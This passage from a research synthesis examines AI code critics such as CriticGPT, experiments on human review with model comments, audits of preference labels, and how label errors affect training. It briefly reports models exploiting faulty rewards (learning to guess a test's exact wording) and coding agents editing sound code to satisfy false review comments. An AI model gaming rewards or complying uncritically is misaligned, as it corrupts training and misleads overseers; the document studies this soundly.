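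A later formula offers a way to think about the choice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI built for its programmers. Maja Trębacz had also devised the search for CriticGPT. They want each comment to have as high a value as possible on this measure, where p is the chance that the comment is correct:

p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

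Suppose a correct comment saves a programmer an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. If p is the probability that a comment is correct, checking it saves time on average when 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) > 0, which means p must be above about 21%. On these numbers, a programmer should want to see some comments that are probably wrong.

A false alarm may do as much damage as a missed bug when it leads a contractor to mark down a correct program. If each wastes an hour, p must instead be above about 54%. The right length for a critique therefore depends on how reliably its readers reject false comments.

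The best number of problems to report also depends on how common bugs are. Both of OpenAI's main test sets contained only programs with known bugs, but contractors also review correct programs, where any bug a critic reports is a false alarm. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) estimates this effect for language models that review short functions. If 30% of the functions had bugs, about 12% of the models' rejections would be of correct code. If 10% had bugs, that share would rise to about 35%, even though the models would be no less accurate.

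A better critic can catch more bugs without raising more false alarms. In OpenAI's later work, a newer model with access to the whole project improved on both measures, although Trębacz and colleagues still had to choose a balance between them. Asking a model to review the code again for bugs it missed has had mixed results. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that this made the model's comments noisier. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), by the same group, tested a similar second review with four models and three automated judges, and found that it raised both the share of known bugs caught and the share of useful comments for all four models.

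## Giving reviewers the critic's comments

A critic that catches bugs improves the training data only if the contractor who rates the answer acts on its comments. The contractor might also believe the critic's false alarms, or stop looking for bugs once the critic has listed a few. Researchers measure these effects by having people review the same material with and without a critic's comments.

### The 2022 experiment on summaries

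OpenAI first tried this with text. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) asked people to write as many criticisms as they could of short summaries. Some worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms from a model and could copy any of them into their list. The assisted reviewers found about 50% more problems.

Saunders and colleagues recognised that a longer list might only mean that people had accepted bad criticisms. So they had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was recorded, much like an inserted bug. Unaided reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time and assisted reviewers 45%. The summary writers judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones.

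The share of valid criticisms therefore hardly changed. But the assisted reviewers wrote more criticisms, so they also wrote more invalid ones, roughly 0.39 per summary instead of 0.23. Summaries are also fairly easy to check. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people needed about ten minutes to evaluate one.

### A review form filled in by the critic

For the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues pre-filled the contractor's review with the critic's comments. The contractor could keep, delete or reword these comments, or add new ones. Contractors often kept or deleted comments, but less often reworded them or added their own.

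In the experiment on summaries, reviewers who ignored the model's criticisms submitted none of them. CriticGPT's comments were pre-filled in the form, so a contractor who ignored them submitted them all and got credit for every bug the critic had caught. Catching a bug in an assisted review is therefore weak evidence that the contractor understood it. The deletions are better evidence that contractors were reading the comments, because each one required a decision.

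McAleese and colleagues tested the assisted reviews on previously caught bugs. Raters judged them comprehensive much more often than unaided reviews, but no more often than CriticGPT's own critiques. Raters preferred assisted reviews to unaided ones 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided reviews 62.8% of the time. The uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, so the contractors' changes did not make the critiques noticeably more popular.

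It may seem odd that a person and a critic together were no more comprehensive than the critic alone. A simple formula for one known bug shows how this can happen. Let c be the critic's catch rate, k the chance that the contractor keeps a comment naming the bug, and m the chance that the contractor finds a bug the critic missed:

assisted catch rate = c × k + (1 − c) × m

With an invented critic that catches 75% of bugs, the results are:

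| Contractor keeps a true comment | Contractor finds a bug the critic missed | Assisted catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 75% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 70% |
| 100% | 40% | 85% |

The first contractor accepts all the critic's comments and adds none, while the second deletes some true comments but finds enough other bugs to get the same result. An overall rate can't show which of them OpenAI's contractors resembled. OpenAI's contractors seldom added comments, so m was probably low, either because they relied on the critic or because the bugs it missed were hard for people to find too.

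The contractors did improve the critiques by removing some of CriticGPT's false alarms. Assisted reviews contained fewer false alarms and nitpicks than CriticGPT's critiques, but still more than unaided reviews.

A company could also reduce false alarms by setting the critic to report fewer problems, but the critiques would then be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than the critic alone did at any setting with a similar rate of false claims. This is the best evidence in the study that people contributed something, since deleting comments at random would have removed true ones as readily as false ones.

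This test used previously caught bugs, so it leaves out bugs that raters miss and programs that are correct. McAleese and colleagues warn that hallucinated bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. They add that critics might remove some human biases from the ratings but introduce new ones, and that consistent biases could make the trained model worse.

### Competition problems, where critiques did not help

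McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people judge code correctly. They used difficult problems similar to those in Code Contests, a collection of competition problems from DeepMind. For each problem, they had a model write many solutions and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing program and could not run any code. Some also saw a critique of each program.

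The critiques did not help significantly. The contractors did slightly better with them, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

McAleese and colleagues report that the critic could not spot the bugs in failed attempts at these hard problems. They suspect that it had too little computation for the task. They needed many attempts from the model to get a passing solution to such a problem, but the critic wrote only one critique of each program. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, researchers who keep sampling will eventually get a correct program, but a critic of similar ability that reads the code once is unlikely to work out why another attempt fails.

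Other features of the test probably made it harder for critiques to help. Contractors could not run the programs to check the critic's claims. They also saw a critique of the correct program, and any serious bug it reported was a false alarm. If the critic reports faults in both programs, the critiques don't help the reader tell which one works.

This experiment used an early critic without the search for longer critiques, so it doesn't show that the final CriticGPT would have failed, let alone that a current model would. McAleese and colleagues expected the same test to give clearer results as critics improved.

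*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes later work on Code Contests in which language models replaced the human judges. Critics endorsed faulty programs more often than they invented objections to correct ones. The invented objections typically came from mistakes in tracing the code step by step, and they can be convincing because they look like careful checking.

In 35% to 70% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong program, depending on the models, it had run only the test cases that the program's author or the critic supplied. A human reviewer who tests only the inputs mentioned in a critique could miss bugs in the same way, although the study did not test people.

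### Professional developers with a ChatGPT review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment on whether developers find more problems when they start from a model's review. The 29 participants averaged about 11 years of programming experience and completed 72 reviews. The six programs, each with a Java and a Python version, ranged from 75 to 528 lines, and participants could run the code and its tests.

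Most of the 48 issues the researchers had inserted, such as duplicated code or a comment that didn't match the program, made the code harder to maintain. Only 22% of the issues in the Java programs and 36% of those in the Python programs affected how the program worked.

Each of the three conditions had 24 reviews. In the first, developers reviewed the code by hand. In the second, they started from a review that ChatGPT had written using GPT-4. In the third, they started from a complete review that named every inserted issue. The researchers wrote the complete review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants it was generated automatically. As in OpenAI's study, developers could keep, change or delete the comments already in the review.

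| | By hand | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Inserted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Time, median | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence from 1 to 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines mentioned across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

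Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues but found no more of the inserted ones. Two outside developers rated each issue's severity from 1 to 3. The inserted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that people found by hand averaged 1.8, and other issues that ChatGPT reported averaged 1.6. ChatGPT's review therefore mostly added minor issues. ChatGPT also missed some serious ones, including a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

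ChatGPT's reviews named 42% of the inserted issues on average. Developers working by hand found about half of the inserted issues. If developers given the reviews had kept every issue ChatGPT named and found half of the rest, they would have found about 71%, but they found about 50%. The issues ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too, which would explain part of the shortfall. Tufano and colleagues think that reading the automatic review first also biased the developers, who found hardly any inserted issues beyond those it named.

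The developers kept an average of 7.1 issues from ChatGPT's review and submitted 11.8 in total, so they must have added about 4.7 of their own, compared with 7.7 when they worked by hand. Some of this drop is harmless, since they didn't need to report issues that ChatGPT had already listed.

Developers who were given ChatGPT's review tended to comment on the same lines as each other, the ones ChatGPT had flagged, although a typical assisted review covered about as many lines as one written by hand. In the Java program for converting numbers, three developers working by hand reported eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such issues from three developers who had ChatGPT's review.

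This matters when a company collects several ratings of the same answer. A second reviewer is useful mainly for catching what the first one missed. If both start from the same critique, they are more likely to miss the same bugs, and their agreement is weaker evidence of whether the code is correct.

Help from a model did not save time either. The assisted reviews took longer on average, but the times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Even with the complete review, developers had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code. Their confidence did not change significantly.

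On average, the developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT reported. Most of those issues may have been valid, or the developers may have been too trusting. The complete review doesn't show which, because every comment in it was true, so a developer who accepted them all without checking would have got a perfect result.

Tufano and colleagues' experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from ChatGPT's review. Their statistical model estimates almost exactly equal odds of finding an inserted issue with and without the review, but the margin of error is wide. For an issue that developers find half the time by hand, the 95% range for how often they would find it with ChatGPT's help is about 33% to 66%. The finding that ChatGPT did not help is therefore much less certain than it appears from the identical medians, and the researchers acknowledge that the study may be statistically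 underpowered.

Existing comments can also broaden a search. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 participants reviewed code, and some could see previous reviewers' comments. The comments helped people find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. For instance, a comment about one missing check might remind a reviewer to look for others.

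### Newer evidence on assisted review

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to trust automated systems too much and check less. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* applies the idea to code review and distinguishes two kinds of error. People may accept a wrong suggestion, or they may overlook a problem because the system didn't mention it.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) studied the first kind in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*. They asked 385 participants to review a code change and accept or reject a proposed revision, which was sometimes incorrect. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Whether the revision was labeled as a person's or an AI's had no detectable effect.

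In that experiment the participants judged a proposed change to the code rather than a comment about a bug. But critiques often suggest changes too, and a suggested fix can be wrong even when the critic has found a real bug, as with CriticGPT's incomplete fix for the "/safedir" function. The results also suggest that people are most likely to accept bad advice when the code is complex, which is also when they most need help.

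The second kind of error is harder to observe in everyday work, because nobody has a record of the bugs that reviewers missed. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of developers using such a tool at work, one respondent worried that reviewers might assume "the bot would have written it" if there were another issue. This is only one person's opinion, but Tufano and colleagues suspected the same behaviour. However, developers in the study closed 26.2% of the tool's comments without acting on them.

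Code authors seem less willing to accept a model's advice than the participants in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues were. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers in those projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people. The two figures measure different things, since keeping a comment that is already in a review takes no effort and changing the code does. A contractor with a pre-filled form is closer to the situation of the experiment's participants.

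*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which a model proposed optional changes to fix the problems described in reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these changes, because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the changes for reviewers and showed them in full only to the code's author.

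A company can also let reviewers decide when to ask for help. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools in a field experiment with practising developers. One produced a review by itself, and the other answered developers' questions. The study examined how developers perceived and used the tools, but did not measure how many bugs the developers caught.

None of these newer studies measured how many known bugs people find with and without a current model's critique. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues warned against trusting model-written reviews too much, but they still relied on the 2024 experiment with 29 developers. In their own tests, Claude Opus 5 found 86% of known bugs with its first ten comments, whereas the ChatGPT reviews in the 2024 experiment named 42% of the inserted issues. The two sets of problems are not comparable, but a critic that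 misses fewer bugs leaves fewer for its readers to overlook. People might also check a better critic less carefully, and only a new experiment would show which effect is larger.

### Telling real help from agreement

If every program in a test has a bug, a reviewer who always agrees with the critic can look almost as good as one who checks its comments. Suppose a test contains 100 buggy and 100 correct programs. The critic points out the bug in 75 of the buggy programs, says nothing about the other 25, and reports a serious but false bug in 40 of the correct ones. Three invented reviewers might do as follows:

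| Reviewer | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the critic | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 70% |
| Always agrees with the critic | 75 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 67.5% |
| Checks the critic's comments | 80 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 84% |

If we count only the buggy programs, the reviewer who always agrees with the critic appears to gain 25 percentage points from its help. But when we include the correct programs, this reviewer makes more mistakes than the one working alone. The gap would be wider if most programs were correct. With 30 buggy programs in every 100, the reviewer who always agrees would be right 64.5% of the time, and the one working alone 78%.

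A good test would therefore include correct programs and randomly decide which reviewers see a critique. It would also report the results separately for four situations:

| Program | Critique | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy | names the bug | Do people accept a true comment? |
| Buggy | misses the bug but mentions other things | Do people stop looking? |
| Correct | reports a false bug | Do people believe a false comment? |
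| Correct | reports nothing serious | Does the critic's silence reassure people? |

In each situation, researchers would compare assisted reviewers with unaided reviewers of the same programs. The comparison in the second row most directly measures the narrowing that Tufano and colleagues described. If unaided reviewers found 30% of the bugs the critic had missed and assisted reviewers found only 15%, the critique would have halved people's chance of finding those bugs. The comparison also controls for difficulty, because both groups would be looking for the same bugs.

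Reviewers should also have to explain why they reject a program, because they can reject a buggy program for the wrong reason. They should write the explanation in their own words, since a comment in a pre-filled form could be the critic's, left unchanged.

Researchers can learn more by asking for a verdict both before and after people see the critique. Iannone and colleagues did this in their experiment on security patches, but they showed people information about authorship instead of a critique. With critiques, researchers could count how many people changed from a wrong verdict to a right one and how many changed from a right one to a wrong one. Some people might change their minds because they had a second chance, so another group should get the second chance without a critique.

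When reviewers read the whole program before seeing the critic's comments, researchers can't test whether the comments would have narrowed that first reading, which limits what they can learn about over-reliance. They would need another group that sees the comments from the start, as OpenAI's contractors did. Comparing the two groups would also test Tufano and colleagues' advice that companies show an automatic review only after people have finished their own.

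Finding programs that are really correct is difficult. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers at Meta using code changes that had drawn useful criticism in an early version but none in the final version. They counted the final versions as clean. The clean and faulty examples come from the same kind of work, so a reviewer can't tell them apart by style or subject. But the final versions may still contain problems that the original reviewers missed.

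Mistaken labels can change the results a great deal. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* estimates that if 10% of functions had bugs, about 35% of rejections would be of correct code. The estimate rises to 59% with a different set of labels for which functions are correct. An apparent false alarm may be a real bug that the tests and earlier reviewers missed, so someone has to examine the disputed programs before counting the reviewers' mistakes.

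## Checking preference data that raters had called flawless

Most of the experiments on assisted review used programs with known problems. But a company with many past ratings doesn't know which of its top-rated answers contain errors. McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to look for such errors in ChatGPT's training data.

### OpenAI's audit

The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". They ran it once per answer, without the search for longer critiques. When the critique reported a problem, a second person, a contractor, reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating.

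In a separate run, second raters scored "flawless" answers without seeing a critique. They rated them similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

OpenAI had trained CriticGPT to review code, but most of the answers in the audit were not code. The audit suggests that a critic trained on code can also find flaws in other kinds of answer. It is weaker evidence of how many bugs raters miss, because McAleese and colleagues give no separate figure for code.

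They report finding hundreds of errors. If that means between 200 and 1,000, contractors must have reviewed roughly 800 to 4,200 flagged answers.

### Why 24% is not the error rate of the data

Contractors reviewed only the answers that the critic had flagged. If the critic flags a share f of all the answers, the confirmed share of the whole is:

confirmed share = 0.24 × f

If the critic had flagged half of the answers, contractors would have confirmed a serious problem in 12% of the whole set. Half is a hypothetical figure. The paper does not report what fraction the critic flagged, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out the real percentage.

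Even with f, the result would not be the true error rate. It would leave out errors in answers that the critic passed and errors that contractors failed to recognise. It would also include any sound answers that contractors marked down for a false reason.

Second raters miss errors too, so the 6% is not the error rate either. In the earlier invented example with 100 bugs, the second reviewer caught 32% of the bugs the first had missed. If OpenAI's second raters did as badly, and all their low ratings were justified, about 19% of the "flawless" answers would have contained a serious error.

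### What could explain the gap between 24% and 6%

The critic may have picked out answers that were worse than average. Its critiques may also have helped people see real errors, or persuaded them to mark down answers that were fine. Only the first two would make the critic useful for an audit.

To separate the effect of selection, OpenAI would have needed people to re-rate the flagged answers without the critiques. If they had marked down, say, 15% of the answers, selection would explain the rise from 6% to 15%, and the critiques would explain the rise from 15% to 24%. Someone would still have to check whether the extra problems were real.

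Some simple arithmetic limits how much selection can explain. Assume that the 6% applies to the whole set of "flawless" answers and that both groups of raters used the same standard. Even if every answer that unaided raters would mark down was among the flagged ones, they would mark down at most 0.06 ÷ f of the flagged answers:

| Share flagged (f) | Confirmed share of all answers | Most that unaided raters would mark down among flagged answers | Least that the critiques must have added |
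|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 60% | nothing |
| 25% | 6% | 24% | nothing |
| 50% | 12% | 12% | 12 points |
| 80% | 19.2% | 7.5% | 16.5 points |

If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers or fewer, selection alone could account for the whole gap. If it flagged half, at least half of the 24% must be due to people reading the critique. Readers could therefore have learned a good deal if the paper had reported f, even without the missing control.

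Contractors clearly did not believe everything CriticGPT claimed, since they confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating in only 24% of the reviews. But some of its claims were false, and contractors can't run an essay or a piece of advice to check a claim about it. They may well have marked down some sound answers in that 24% by mistake.

The researchers also tried ranking answers for human review by the reward model's score for each critique. Answers with high-scoring critiques were more likely to have a real problem, and their critiques contained fewer hallucinations. Ranking is useful when reviewers have time for only some of the flagged answers. But the confirmed rate will be higher among the top-ranked answers than among all flagged answers, so a company should not multiply it by f.

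### Other audits of labels on code

A second rater's disagreement doesn't necessarily show that a label is wrong. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on a website where people compare programs from two models and can run and edit them before choosing. Voters gave an overall preference and could also separately judge qualities such as correctness, efficiency, maintainability and interface design. Someone who later disagrees with an overall vote may have found a bug that the voter missed, or may care more about one of the other qualities.

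Measurable properties of the code avoid this problem. In the study by Liu and colleagues, developers' majority verdicts on correctness were 84.9% accurate. The same developers also judged which of two programs was faster, and those verdicts were 74.9% accurate when checked against a count of processor instructions. These ratings came from an experiment, though, and may not be typical of those in a company's training data.

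Two audits by OpenAI provide public numbers for the calculation with f. Both examined coding benchmarks, so the faulty labels were the tests that decide whether a model's code is right. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts had independently reviewed each candidate task before OpenAI settled on 500. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers later re-examined 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned.

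OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks and confirmed flaws in 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole set (0.276 × 0.594). The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks that were especially likely to be flawed. Epoch AI put the share of invalid tasks lower, at roughly 5% to 10%, and noted that its estimate depended on how strict the criterion was.

The second audit covered SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which makes f about 39%. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately:

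| Reviewers | Tasks judged broken | Share of flagged tasks | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, with a researcher's final judgement | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |
| Software engineers, five per task | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

The two groups reviewed the same flagged tasks, but the shares they confirmed as faulty differed by 17 percentage points. The engineers formed their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis, which reduced the risk that the analysis would sway them. But they reviewed only flagged tasks, and if they knew this, they had reason to expect a fault. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

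Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, checked a sample of the tasks that passed their audit of SWE-Gym, a training set in which a model tries to fix a reported problem in a real project and earns a reward if its fix passes hidden tests. In the audit, two AI models looked for tests that would reject a correct fix. A test counted as faulty only if an AI agent wrote a reasonable alternative fix and the test rejected it when run.

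By this standard, 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks had a faulty test. The researchers also checked 79 randomly chosen tasks that had passed the audit and found faulty tests in two of them (2.5%), though with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 9%. The audit had therefore found most of the faults it was looking for.

They also looked for wrong fixes that passed the tests, which are the closest equivalent to a bug that a rater misses. Of 1,854 different fixes that passed, 26.1% were wrong, and a script showed that each of these broke something that had worked before. The auditors could not decide whether another 37.3% were wrong. Two of the researchers then judged 15 of the supposedly wrong fixes without seeing the verdicts. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed that 12 were. A failing script is strong evidence, but people can still disagree about whether the failure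 matters.

The tests themselves may not even run. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* describes a public set of correct and buggy programs whose tests had this form:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
    assert candidate([]) == []
    assert candidate([5]) == [5]
```

This code defines a function called `check` but never calls it, so Python never runs the assertions. Every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. When the researchers called the function, all 252 failed, and so did 26 of the 533 reference programs that were supposed to be correct. Anyone auditing human ratings against tests can catch this error by first confirming that a program known to be wrong fails them.

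### An audit procedure

A company that wants to know how many errors its top-rated answers contain could proceed as follows:

1. Run the critic on every answer and record the share it flags.
2. Draw a random sample of flagged answers and another of unflagged ones, and mix them so that reviewers can't tell which is which.
3. Have reviewers rate each answer before they see a critique.
4. For the flagged answers, show the critique to a random half of the reviewers and ask everyone to rate the answer again.
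5. Check whether each reported problem is real. For code, find an input that makes the program fail.
6. Multiply the confirmed rate in each sample by the number of answers it represents, and add the results.

Step 3 provides the control that OpenAI's audit lacked. Step 4 shows how much more the critique changes ratings than a second look alone would, and step 5 shows which of those changes were justified.

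Suppose a company has 10,000 top-rated answers and the critic flags 3,000. Reviewers examine 300 flagged and 300 unflagged answers, and confirm errors in 60 and 9 of them:

| | Answers | Confirmed in sample | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 60 of 300 (20%) | 600 |
| Unflagged | 7,000 | 9 of 300 (3%) | 210 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 810 (8.1%) |

If the company didn't sample the unflagged answers, it would report an error rate of 6% and overlook about a quarter of the errors. The estimate for the unflagged answers is imprecise, because nine errors in a sample of 300 are consistent with about 100 to 400 errors in the whole group. The total still excludes errors that every reviewer misses.

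Once the company has its estimate, it can review the remaining flagged answers in order of the critique's reward score, since the aim is then to find as many errors as possible.

Sampling also saves money. Liu and colleagues estimate that paying three developers California's minimum wage to judge one pair of programs costs $6.10. At that price, 600 pairs would cost about $3,700 and 10,000 pairs $61,000. Longer programs and better-paid reviewers would cost considerably more.

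The company must then decide what to do with the bad records. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning four sets of chatbot preferences, none of them specifically about code. The most reliable method used six reward models and removed a pair of answers if most of the models preferred the one labeled as worse. On a set about safety, this raised the trained model's average score from 6.3 to 8.5. Swapping the labels in those pairs instead lowered it to 3.2.

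Yeh and Li found that many of the suspect pairs in another dataset had vague requests that led to two poor answers. Swapping the labels doesn't fix these pairs. It also doesn't help when both programs in a pair are buggy, because it only rewards a different bug. A contractor who has confirmed an error can instead re-rate both answers, or remove the pair if neither deserves to win.

Cleaning the data can also make the trained model worse. When Yeh and Li used a single model to choose which pairs to remove from one set, the trained model's score fell from 6.5 to 5.7. They had no record of which labels were wrong, so they could not measure how many good pairs each method removed.

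### How label errors affect trained models

McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on their corrected ratings, so the audit does not show how much the errors mattered. Other studies have added errors to training data or removed them.

Reward models can score well on tests despite many random errors in their training data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with random labels in a quarter of its data scored 0.804 on a standard test, close to its score with clean labels. With random labels in half of the data, it scored 0.757. But a reward model's test score doesn't show what happens when another model trains against it.

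That damage may appear only later in training. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reported a win rate of 74.3% for chatbots trained with a clean reward model and 48.7% for those trained with a noisy one. In a simulated version of the training, answer quality under the noisy reward model began to fall in the later stages. Longer training gives a model more chances to exploit faults in the reward.

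*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no harmless level of error in the data when the reward comes from comparing answers with a stored solution. Performance was measurably worse when 20% to 30% of the data was wrong. When half was wrong, none of the improved training algorithms recovered the lost performance.

For code, the audit of SWE-Gym provides the most direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs for each set. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, a common filter that takes much less work, brought no such gain.

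This is because, in training, the model attempts each task eight times and learns by comparing the rewards of those attempts. If a faulty test rejects all eight, the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing. A test that rejects only some correct fixes does more harm. One task was to add a warning when programmers used an outdated feature, but the hidden test required the exact wording from the original project. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. The two that reproduced the expected sentence received the reward, while four others failed only because of their wording, so the model was learning to guess the sentence.

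The evidence on wrong code that passes its tests is less clear, although this error is more like a missed bug. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes, but the trained model's scores did not change detectably. The earlier experiment with weak tests, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, also found little visible harm. However, the held-out tasks in the SWE-Gym study kept their original tests, which also accept some wrong fixes, so the scores could not show whether the model had learned to write fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues also cite Arctic-SWE, a study of 4,889 tasks in which stronger tests improved the trained model, though with only one run per condition.

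McAleese and colleagues warned that correcting labels with a critic could replace people's scattered mistakes with more consistent ones. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a strong bias of this kind in AI judges that compared correct solutions to programming problems with incorrect ones written by GPT-4. Without running the code, the judges chose the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

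Collecting more ratings would not fix this. If three judges each picked the correct program 31% of the time and erred independently, their majority would pick it only 23% of the time. Running the code raised the accuracy of a GPT-3.5 judge from 31% to 71%.

A critic's bias can be harder to notice when each comment seems reasonable. Suppose a critic often objects that a function doesn't handle unexpected errors, and contractors lower the rating each time. A model trained on those ratings may start to wrap every function in code that catches errors and hides them, which makes real bugs harder to find. In June 2024 OpenAI said it was beginning to build critics like CriticGPT into its rating process, where one such bias could affect a very large number of ratings. To look for this, a company can take the ratings that changed after an audit, group them by type of complaint, and test a sample from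 the most common types.

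## Measuring review of repository changes written by coding agents

In most studies so far, people reviewed short programs they could read from top to bottom. A coding agent instead works on an existing project. It often edits several files at once and submits the edits as a pull request, a proposed change that becomes part of the project only when someone merges (accepts) it.

### Bugs that no single file shows

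Suppose an agent changes how a project looks up customer accounts:

```python
# accounts.py, after the agent's edit
def find_account(account_id):
    return accounts.get(account_id)    # was: accounts[account_id]

# billing.py, which the agent left alone
try:
    account = find_account(account_id)
except KeyError:
    account = create_account(account_id)
```

Before the edit, looking up a missing account raised a `KeyError`, which the billing code handled by creating the account. Now the lookup returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and the billing code continues without an account. Each file looks fine by itself. A pull request shows only the changed lines and a little surrounding code, so a reviewer would have to search the project for every use of `find_account` to notice the problem.

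Deciding whether a reviewer caught the bug is also harder, because one reviewer might comment on the lookup and another on the billing code, while a third might only ask for a test with a missing account.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, a review agent's odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines. Such bugs made up 46.1% of those in the open-source projects tested, but only 22.8% of those in two large projects at one company, where agents caught far fewer bugs. Agents also did worse on larger changes and on changes that mixed code, tests and settings. In some failures, the agent had trusted a misleading description or comment.

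The open-source projects averaged about 3,000 source files, and the company's more than 100,000, so nobody has a complete list of their bugs.

There is also too much code for people to read. By October 2025, OpenAI's automatic reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, according to Trębacz and colleagues. At fifty minutes each, the typical time OpenAI's contractors spent on one short program, reviewing them by hand would require more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days.

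### What OpenAI's reviewer found

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described an automated reviewer that can open any file in a project and run code. It commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

Like the 24% in OpenAI's audit, the 36% includes false alarms and leaves out missed bugs, so it is not an error rate. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, so that programmers would trust the comments. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how often the reviewer commented on human-written pull requests, so the 36% can't show whether Codex's code was worse than human code.

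A comment that leads to a code change is not necessarily correct either. Two invented sets of 100 comments show how little the 46% reveals:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct comments | 50 | 30 |
| Correct comments acted on | 40 | 27 |
| False comments acted on | 6 | 19 |
| All comments acted on | 46 | 46 |

In set A, 87% of the comments that led to a change were correct, compared with 59% in set B. OpenAI would see 46% in both cases.

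Authors may act on a false comment because complying is quicker than arguing, and agents may be especially compliant. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave coding agents the comments that GitHub Copilot had made on five pull requests without defects. Agents based on two models, Haiku and Sonnet, each edited the code unnecessarily in 12 of 15 runs. Five pull requests is a small sample, but OpenAI's programmers often use Codex to respond to review comments, so false comments may have prompted some of the changes behind the 46%.

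Conversely, an author may ignore a correct comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which 60% to 70% of model-written comments remained unresolved. Some of those comments were probably correct. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer made more mistakes on Codex's code, or that people put less effort into repairing a change they didn't write and can easily discard.

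### Deciding whether to show a comment

OpenAI's rule for showing a comment, introduced earlier with CriticGPT's length setting, starts with the expected benefit of a correct comment and subtracts the effort of checking it and the expected harm of a false alarm.

Suppose the reviewer has two possible comments on a pull request. One warns that the change will delete customer records, and the other points out a spelling mistake in a programmer's note. With invented costs in minutes:

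| | Deleted records | Spelling mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the comment is correct | 40% | 95% |
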